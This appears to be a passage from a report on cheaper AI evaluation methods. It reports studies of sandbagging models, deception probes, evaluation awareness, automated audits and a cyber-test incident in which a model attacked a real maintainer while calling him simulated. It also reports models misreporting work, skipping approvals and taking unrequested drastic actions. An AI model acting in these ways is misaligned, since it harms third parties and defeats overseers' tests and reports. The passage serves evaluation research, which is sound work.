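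Two of the five models were underperforming. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless it received a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required tools. The red team made the three harmless models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with inactive layers to look like a large one.

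In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but it could not train them. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, and it classified two of the five models correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

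| Method | Cedar (sandbagging) | Oak (sandbagging) | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Mild suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
| Varying prompts | Missed | Score rose 8 points, flagged | Similar or larger rises |
| Deception probes | Correct signal, which the team did not trust | No useful signal | False alarms |
| Anti-refusal training | No gain | No gain | No gain |
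| Fine-tuning on a different test | Large gains | No gain on the hacking puzzles | Some gains |
| Fine-tuning on one solved example from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery, but only after the game | Some gains of about 10 points |

A deception probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activations.

The table contains this section's strongest evidence for thorough elicitation. Fine-tuning on just one solved example per test lifted Cedar's scores above the level its password produced. But the blue team ran out of time before it could do the same with the hacking puzzles. It fine-tuned Oak on examples from other tests instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and dropped a correct suspicion. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one solved puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. They also think the team would probably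 have cleared Yew if it had had time to train it. Finishing the fine-tuning might therefore have raised the number of correct verdicts from two to four.

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning recovered nothing when the training examples did not match the context of the test.

A gain from fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions although it was not sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points but had been concealing only 13, so the training also added or drew out something else. Luck probably inflated some of the results, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test.

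Evaluators who want to know what a model can do can use its score after fine-tuning, regardless of why the earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. But that score can overstate the model's ability. Several models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the example game.

The study had only two sandbagging models in its main game, both built from the same Llama model, so the table can't give reliable detection rates. The failure of anti-refusal training also conflicts with the findings of *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

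### Cheaper ways to detect sandbagging

Several detectors that are easy to run seem to work very well until researchers make the target harder. In the earlier report *White Box Control at UK AISI*, probes performed very well on models that had only been told to sandbag. Adding random noise to a model's weights roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag, but in the auditing games the average rise was 9% on tests that the models sandbagged and 4% on tests where they performed normally.

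In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that their text-based lie detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. An alternative that checks whether answers stay consistent across contexts caught 67%, with false alarms in 5% of honest cases.

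The same researchers develop this idea in *Same Question, Different Lies*. A model that is pretending it can't do something has to choose where to fail each time, so its answers vary more when the question is reworded than those of a model that really can't, which tends to repeat the same mistakes. This check needs no access to the model's internals, so it is a sensible addition to a light protocol, but at 67% sensitivity it would still miss a third of cases of pretending.

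Simply asking the model takes even less effort, but it works badly. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked a range of models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar and two other sandbagging models denied having a password. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on three questions, and one with 8 billion parameters did so on six.

Even training can fail to draw out a model's abilities if evaluators choose the wrong kind. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning did not recover the abilities of strongly locked models. Fine-tuning on good solutions recovered those abilities within about 10 to 100 training steps. For a programming test, filtered solutions from a smaller model were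 enough. This is encouraging for evaluators of a leading model, because they have no stronger model to supply solved examples, whereas the blue team did.

### Who should do the eliciting

In the experiments so far, researchers had hidden the abilities on purpose. For an ordinary model, evaluators need to know how much elicitation improves performance beyond the developer's own training. METR measured this in March 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-4, using 195 moderately easy tasks such as fixing a server, writing code and answering research questions.

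METR found that, with the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks before post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) and about 30% in its June 2023 release, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. The success rate rose another 8 points to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

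That result doesn't rule out a gain from further elicitation. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. A 16-point gain would mean completing 50% more tasks.

The study suggests that developers should do most of the work of drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI's work produced the big jump, and an outside tester who received only the raw model would have missed it. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, without full access to the weights. Outside testers will usually do better to start with the developer's best version of the model and scaffold, and spend their time looking for failures the developer overlooked.

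Evaluators still need to look for ways to draw out what a model can do. Training that makes a good product may leave a model too ready to refuse or to hand the work back to the user, and a developer has little commercial reason to fix behavior that matters only in a dangerous-capability test. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally have another team try to improve them.

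Using an off-the-shelf scaffold to save time can also understate what a model can do. METR tried two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

Later results make it risky to apply the small gain METR found to current models. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while several newer models were still making progress on AISI's cyber range at 100 million tokens. The gain also depends heavily on the task. For example, a new scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo far more at exploiting software flaws. METR warned that OpenAI had probably done less to optimise dangerous abilities than the general ones METR tested, so the dangerous ones might have more room for improvement.

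### Two purposes of elicitation

How much an evaluator loses by skipping a technique depends on what the test is for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model could become if something in real use unlocks behaviour that the tests did not, for example because the model had been sandbagging.

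For human-bounding, evaluators can compare themselves with the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people and probably more skill than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. UK AISI similarly considers the technical ability, expertise and computing power available to different malicious actors. A light protocol with a smaller team covers weaker attackers, but evaluators can still say roughly which ones. Skipping fine-tuning matters little if attackers can reach the model only through a chat window, but far more if they can download or steal the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

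Generalization-bounding offers no such comparison, and extra effort on the wrong technique may achieve nothing. The blue team tried more than a dozen prompts on Cedar, and there is little reason to think another dozen would have exposed it. According to Redwood Research, evaluators have two ways to deal with possible sandbagging. They can argue that the model is unlikely to do it, in which case they only need to prompt a version that doesn't refuse, and they can use that version for many tests. Or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and argue that this would have removed any sandbagging.

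A light protocol that leaves out fine-tuning depends entirely on the claim that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research thought this claim was reasonable for the models available at the time, which seemed barely able to reason about sandbagging. It is harder to assume now, because Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about it, although they were less inclined to act on such plans. Weak elicitation therefore probably harms generalization-bounding more than human-bounding, at least when attackers can't fine-tune the model.

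Fine-tuning can also fail to draw out what a model can do. Suppose evaluators train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training does nothing to correct the sandbagging. Oak, which underperformed only at hacking, was missed in much the same way. Training on human solutions can also hold a model back if it would do better with a strategy that no person would use.

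### Agents that fail to cause harm

Propensity evaluations need elicitation, as capability evaluations do, because not doing something harmful is weak evidence of restraint if the agent could not have done it.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates restraint from inability in agents that operate smartphones. It collects 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap could cause harm, such as a payment page that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. The agent might also do neither, for instance by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen, which avoids the payment but shows no judgment.

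The researchers tested eight agents and could score 684 of the moments automatically. Four of the agents show the range:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

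AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19% of cases, but an evaluation that counted only harmful actions would rate it as harmless 90.5% of the time, slightly better than Gemini. Gemini is well ahead in the last column, which shows safe actions as a share of safe and unsafe actions combined.

Across the eight agents, general skill at using phones correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once an agent acted. So the "neither" outcomes mostly reflect a lack of ability, and more capable agents are not reliably safer.

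Poor elicitation can also make models look safer than they are. In the study, Tang and colleagues withheld screenshots on a subset of 200 moments from the agents they could run through developers' interfaces. The average share of "neither" outcomes rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. An evaluator whose scaffold failed to pass on screenshots would therefore have recorded about two-thirds fewer unsafe actions from the same models.

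Some outcomes scored as "neither" were reasonable choices. The researchers found that the agent had asked the user for guidance in 98 of 2,390 cases, and counting these as safe did not change the ranking. The safe share of relevant actions also has a weakness, because each agent's figure covers only the cases it could handle. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from fewer than a third of the cases, which may have been the easier ones.

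Recording three outcomes takes more preparation than counting harms, because someone has to define both the safe and the unsafe action for every situation. The extra work matters most for weak agents with low harm rates. If AutoGLM's developer improved its ability to read screens but not its judgment, and the safe share of its actions stayed at two-thirds, its rate of unsafe actions could rise from 9.5% towards 33%.

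## Templated and machine-written test scenarios

A propensity evaluation puts a model into many situations, each with its own files, users and software. Evaluators can fill in templates or have another model write the scenarios and act them out, instead of building each one by hand.

### How evaluators mass-produce scenarios

A template is a scenario with blanks. An evaluator might write one about a model that comes across a colleague's password during an office task, and let a script fill in different names and companies. Each further scenario then takes almost no effort to produce, and the same scoring rule applies to all of them. A language model can write more varied versions, with new wording or a new plot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) expanded 12 coding scenarios to 24 by adding a rephrased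 version of each.

Templates and variants save writing, but the evaluator still needs an environment that responds to what the model does. Automated auditors supply that as well. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. An audit with Petri works like this:

1. The evaluator writes a seed, a short instruction that describes the situation to create or the behaviour to look for.
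2. An auditor model invents the details, writes the target model's instructions and plays the user.
3. When the target tries to read a file or run a command, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor keeps the story going for a set number of turns. It can also rewind and try another approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with misuse and other kinds of misbehaviour.

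The office, the computer and the colleagues exist only as text, so a new scenario needs no engineering. Bloom, a related tool from Anthropic, also automates writing the seeds. It starts from a description of one behaviour, has a model invent many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often the behaviour appears.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a more elaborate audit, with 2,600 sessions per model that a judge scores on several dozen dimensions. People wrote most of the roughly 1,300 scenario descriptions, and the auditor improvises from them. Some sessions use real software on isolated computers, and some begin with a real session from inside the company.

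### Many versions of a few situations

A thousand variants of one scenario can still leave most of a model's behaviour untested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studied coding agents that go further than the user asked. The study cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one according to one of three seed scenarios. In the first, the user only asks questions and never requests a change. In the second, the agent's own credentials fail and a colleague's are in a nearby file. In the third, a file that the agent needs to edit is locked.

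They ran three models on all 300 combinations. The share of audits in which the behaviour occurred ranged from 1% to 94%, and the seed largely determined its order of magnitude. Each model was also the worst on a different seed: Kimi K3 when the user only asked questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro with the colleague's credentials, and GPT-5.6 Terra with the locked file. An evaluator who had used one seed would have named one of these models as the most overeager, and running it on a thousand more sessions would only have made that verdict look more certain. (Variants of one scenario also tend to succeed or fail together, so they are worth less than their number suggests.)

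On a general 1-to-10 scale of overeagerness, changing the seed moved a model's average by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while models tested on the same seed differed by at most 0.43 points. An evaluator with limited time would therefore probably learn more from testing a new kind of situation than from running another batch of variants.

Automated auditors also leave out situations that are hard to simulate. Anthropic lists very long sessions, scenarios with several agents and impossible tasks among the blind spots of its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditors that have to play malicious users either refuse or fail to get harmful work out of the target, which makes estimates of catastrophic misuse too optimistic. Anthropic partly deals with this by running half of its sessions with an auditor that hasn't been trained to refuse.

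### Cues that give the answer away

Mass-produced scenarios often share superficial features that are unrelated to danger but correlate with the right answer. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such features in three datasets used to test guards, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions.

Rules too crude to capture what the agent was doing could still detect unsafe behavior in two datasets. In one, a rule that used only the average length of the agent's commands could pick out the attack from a random pair of one attack and one honest run about 91% of the time. In the other, a lookup table that recorded only which tools had usually appeared in unsafe steps scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Its score fell to 0.50 on a subject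 area that was not in the data used to build it.

In the third dataset, a rule that labelled every step unsafe had an F1 score of 0.84. Its specificity was zero, but this barely lowered its F1 score because most of the steps were unsafe. A guard that scores 0.84 on this dataset might therefore be unable to tell safe steps from unsafe ones.

A cue can predict the answer without guards relying on it, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested for reliance by changing the superficial features of 64 steps while trying to keep each action and its risk the same. One change lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate by about 8 percentage points, and another raised it by about 11. Simple reformatting did not account for either effect. GPT-5.6 Luna barely responded to the same changes, and a purpose-built guard changed its decision on only 3 of the 64 steps after the first change.

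Haiku also still blocked every unsafe action, so the edits affected its false alarms but not its sensitivity. Some of the cues carry real information about risk, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't conclude that the benchmarks are broken. The lookup table's collapse is the better warning, because an evaluator who tested only on familiar subject areas would have missed it. Testing a guard on whole subject areas that were kept out of its development data is an easy precaution.

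### Models that recognise the test

In a propensity evaluation, superficial cues can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in two main ways. Some count how often a model mentions a test without being asked, which gives a lower bound because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Others ask the model to tell tests from real use, which is closer to an upper bound because a model that can do this when asked may not do so unprompted.

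Ahlqvist and colleagues used the second method on ordinary Petri audits. In each comparison, they showed a model one audit and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the audit in 14% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

AISI found something similar when it tested Opus 4.8 before release, according to the system card. The model reliably distinguished AISI's evaluations from real use. On a harder test, telling real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time. Mythos Preview also scored 79%, and the older Opus 4.7 scored 68%. Since the tasks were the same, the model must have noticed something about how the copies were written or staged.

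Anthropic asked Opus 4.8, at the end of a transcript, how likely it was that everything so far had been a synthetic evaluation. The model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from 89 real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic found this concerning because it had put far more work into realism than most evaluators do. It suspects the model recognized subtle habits of style and storytelling in machine-written text, which are hard to remove. The model had more trouble with audits that continued a real session on a real isolated computer. That is encouraging, but those transcripts are almost entirely real, and the real material may have outweighed the few synthetic turns at the end.

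These results don't show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic investigated this by comparing the model's activations on prompts about being tested or watched with its activations on matched prompts about something else, and treated the difference as a signal of awareness. It then weakened three such signals, one at a time, while the model went through 200 audit scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It more often deceived users, cooperated with misuse and left out important facts. Behaviour that had been almost absent, such as seeking power, remained rare.

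The control experiment makes this harder to interpret. Anthropic also weakened signals unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. The model again talked less about tests and misbehaved more, though the effects were generally smaller. Weakening one of these unrelated signals reduced talk of tests about as much as weakening the test-related ones did. Weakening the signals also made the model's output worse in general. Some of the extra misbehaviour therefore came from disturbing the model, whichever signal was weakened. As a hypothetical example, if suppressing awareness of testing raised a misbehaviour score by 0.5 and suppressing an unrelated signal raised it by 0.3, only 0.2 could be attributed to awareness.

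In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway or failed to mention it. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of a test makes the model a little more honest and thorough. But disturbing the model's internals might produce the same pattern. Anthropic also chose scenarios where the model was somewhat more likely than usual to mention a test, so the effect on the whole audit may be smaller. For Opus 4.8, the evidence suggests a modest bias of uncertain size.

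### What more realistic audits find

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri harder to recognise. Before each of the auditor's moves, their version drafts four candidates, revises each twice using criticism from a copy of the target model, and keeps the one that looks most like real use. This raised the audit's win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The two stronger models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could still recognise the audits easily.

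But the change was enough to bring out different behaviour. In ordinary audits, the user tended to announce a harmful plan and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic ones, the harm emerged gradually during routine work for a plausible boss, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported work it had not done and skipped approval steps in long tasks. An evaluator who ran only the ordinary audits would have underestimated these problems.

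GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored better in the realistic audits. Much of its bad score in ordinary audits came from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor had presented it with documented wrongdoing and nobody to turn to. The realistic audits rarely created that situation. Crude scenarios can therefore exaggerate one kind of misbehaviour while hiding another.

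Realism also takes money that could be spent on longer audits. For about the same cost, the researchers could give an ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several approaches. The worst of these attempts contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did. If current models rarely adjust their behaviour to a test, as Ahlqvist and colleagues believe, more attempts are a better use of the money for finding misbehaviour. Realism matters more when evaluators want to treat good behaviour as evidence, or when they suspect that the model is behaving well because it is being tested.

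### Asking a model and watching it act

The easiest way to test a model is to describe a situation and ask it whether some action would be harmful, which takes seconds and requires no environment. An incident at AISI gave researchers an unusual chance to compare a model's answers to such questions with its actions.

In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking puzzle with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and described that person in its reasoning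 as a simulated character. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in October without an internet connection. They took the scaffold's summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the situation.

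With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. A section explicitly ordering it not to attack cut attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

An evaluator who relied on questions would have correctly concluded that Mythos 5 understood the harm, but might have wrongly inferred that it would hold back. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions to some degree. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. In this case, the questions measured what the model could recognise but gave little indication of what it would do halfway through a long and difficult task.

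The replay covers a single incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't know how far the result extends beyond hacking tasks. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that lets a task continue. All the invalid arguments they catalogued led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some were very weak, such as the argument that the environment must be synthetic because its clock showed 2026, the correct year.

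### One hundred machine-written scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers had an automated pipeline write 100 different hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. They then used Petri to test eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to attack an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

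| Model | Runs | Attempted attacks | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
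| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that an evaluator would want to see. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since about three-quarters of its runs ended early when the transcript ran out of room.

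Opus 5.5's good result is also hard to trust because the model may have recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. Later Claude models were much more likely to suspect such a test, and they also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

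In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test can overestimate the danger. The simulation was too unconvincing to give a clear answer about GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, so the researchers left the model out of the main replay results.

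Evaluators still shouldn't dismiss an attack just because the model called its surroundings fake. Mythos 5 called its surroundings fake in the original incident and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models suspected they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though the work was real. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence whatever the model believed at the time.

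### The case for automated scenarios

The 100 scenarios also show the value of automation. No team could have built 100 cyber ranges by hand in the same time. The hand-built puzzle had exposed unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The machine-written set exposed attempted attacks by six of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, without putting anyone outside the test at risk.

An automated audit is also easy to repeat. Anthropic ran the same version of the audit on Opus 4.8 as on Mythos Preview, with two auditor models. Switching auditors never reversed a significant difference between two target models. Meridian Labs (the non-profit that now maintains Petri) and AISI ran a shared set of 346 seeds on models from several developers. Human red-teamers would struggle to test every model in the same way.

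Automated auditors can recreate serious misbehaviour from very little information. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the four steps of the July break-in at Hugging Face with a simple system built on Petri. The auditor received only a general description of each behaviour and little or nothing about the original environment. It elicited all four behaviours, although some took far more tries than others. The target was GLM 5.2 rather than the OpenAI models that had broken in, so the experiment shows that such scenarios can elicit the behaviour but can't confirm why those models did it.

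In both that experiment and AISI's, the researchers already knew what to look for. Finding a known problem is less impressive than finding one before it has harmed anyone, and there is less evidence that audits can do the latter. The best example here is Opus 4.8's misreporting, which turned up in realistic versions of general-purpose seeds.

Direct comparisons between automated and hand-built audits are scarce. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) used both machine-written and manually designed seeds, but Petri simulated the environment. A rough comparison is possible for Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned action in 21% of runs on the real puzzle and attempted an attack in 60% of runs on simulated scenarios. The simulated scenarios targeted this behaviour, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are a more sensitive test. It does show that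 simulation didn't hide the problem in a model that rarely suspected an alignment test.

Lim and Neo provide a cleaner comparison, though only of realism. They used the same three seeds and three models, and had an auditor either continue a real coding session or build the whole scenario from scratch in Petri. A judge model then compared each audit with a real transcript. It picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, almost as often as untouched real sessions (43%), and the Petri audits 29% of the time. The models voiced suspicion of a test in 5 of the 900 continued sessions, compared with 1 of 100 real ones.

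Starting from real sessions recovers much of the realism that full automation loses and takes far less labour than building an environment by hand. Its main limit is the supply of sessions. Lim and Neo could draw on a public collection of coding work, but there are few real transcripts of models that had a chance to sabotage safety research or take over a company's systems. For those situations, evaluators still have to invent most of the scenario.

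## Fewer tasks, scenarios and repeated runs

Even when a model writes the scenarios, each session takes computing time, and someone has to check the worrying ones. Evaluators can reduce both the computing and the checking by using fewer tasks or scenarios, fewer variants of each, or fewer runs of the same one. How much less they detect depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is and how similar the sessions are. They can calculate much of this loss before running anything.

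### What a clean audit rules out

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 had 2,600 sessions. If some kind of misbehaviour, such as copying private data to an outside server, appeared in none of them, its true rate could still be above zero.

As with repeated tries at a task, the chance of *n* clean independent sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the rate of misbehaviour per session. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

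(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,600 clean sessions the limit is about 0.12%, and for 260 it is about 1.2%. A million deployed sessions of the same kind could therefore contain up to about 1,150 events if the full audit found none, or 11,500 if the short one found none. These are the highest plausible counts, and the true number may be zero.

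The result applies only to scenarios of the same kind. Auditors write scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. It could also be higher, if the model behaved well because it detected the test.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that each audit sees the behaviour at least once:

| True rate | 2,600 sessions | 260 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 93% |
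| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 3% |

Cutting the audit by 90% barely reduces the chance of detecting behaviour that occurs in one session in 100. But the shorter audit would probably miss behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000, which the full audit would probably detect. Neither audit is much use for detecting behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000, although that rate would still mean 100 events in a million sessions.

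### Variants of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes independent sessions, but variants of one scenario are not independent. If a model leaves a colleague's password alone in one version of an office task, it will probably do the same when the names and the company change. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same scenario. It is 0 if knowing one outcome does not help predict the other, and 1 if the two outcomes are always the same.

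Take *m* variants of a scenario, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains *m* terms of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is what independent sessions would give. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of sessions by it gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. With 26 variants of each of 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.3 = 8.5, so 2,600 sessions carry the information of about 306. The upper limit rises from 0.12% to about 1%, or roughly 10,000 events in a million sessions. (The formula is exact for the variance of an average and only approximate for a count of zero.)

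Different ways of arranging an audit have very different limits at the same correlation:

| Scenarios × variants | Sessions | Equivalent independent sessions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 × 1 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0.12% |
| 100 × 26 | 2,600 | 306 | 1.0% |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 227 | 1.3% |
| 260 × 1 | 260 | 260 | 1.2% |
| 10 × 26 | 260 | 31 | 10% |

An audit with 260 different scenarios is nearly as informative as one with 2,600 sessions made up of 26 variants of each of 100 scenarios. If evaluators must cut, they should cut variants before scenarios. The benefit of adding variants is also limited, because one scenario can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent sessions, where ρ is the correlation between results from variants of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.3, 100 scenarios can never provide more information than about 333 independent sessions, however many variants are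 added.

Anthropic's real audit spread its sessions much more widely than the second row, using roughly 1,300 scenario descriptions with about two sessions each. At the same correlation, those sessions would be equivalent to 2,000 independent ones and give a limit of 0.15%. But many of the descriptions may share a theme, which would further reduce the equivalent number of independent sessions.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and it can't be estimated from an audit with no observed misbehaviour, because the outcomes don't vary. Evaluators have to use an estimate from a more common behaviour or assume the worst case, in which all variants of a scenario turn out the same way. The 2,600 sessions then count as 100, and the limit is 3%. In Lim and Neo's overeagerness study, the rate of misbehaviour depended largely on the seed, which suggests that correlations can be high.

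Some of the zeros in the previous section are weaker evidence after this adjustment. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 simulated runs, and Mythos 5.1 attempted one. If the runs were independent, the upper limits on their attack rates would be 1% and 1.6% (a single event raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7). But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, about three runs each, and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario would raise the limits to 1.6% and 2.5%. Both models still clearly attack less often than Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, but we can't tell from these results which of the two attacks less.

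### Repeated runs of the same task

Capability evaluators face the same choice when they decide how often to repeat each task. METR estimates time horizons from 228 software tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed its results for 26 models. A model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model, and repeating one gives no information about the others.

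METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rate on the mixed third was 50%, the results of two runs of the same task would have a correlation of about two-thirds. METR's six runs per task would then provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

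Suppose an evaluator can do only a sixth of the runs needed to test 228 tasks six times each. Running all 228 tasks once would make the confidence interval for the average score about 18% wider than with the full set of runs. Running 38 tasks six times each would make it about 145% wider. Dropping repeat runs is therefore one of the less damaging shortcuts for estimating an average score.

Cutting repeated runs is riskier when a single success matters, as when Mythos Preview took over a network in three of ten attempts. An evaluator could run every task once, then rerun the most dangerous ones that the model failed.

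### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Thin samples have already made published estimates of model capabilities hard to use. METR sets its main time horizon at a 50% success rate and finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

where *t* is the time a skilled human needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks close to the horizon do most to fix its position.

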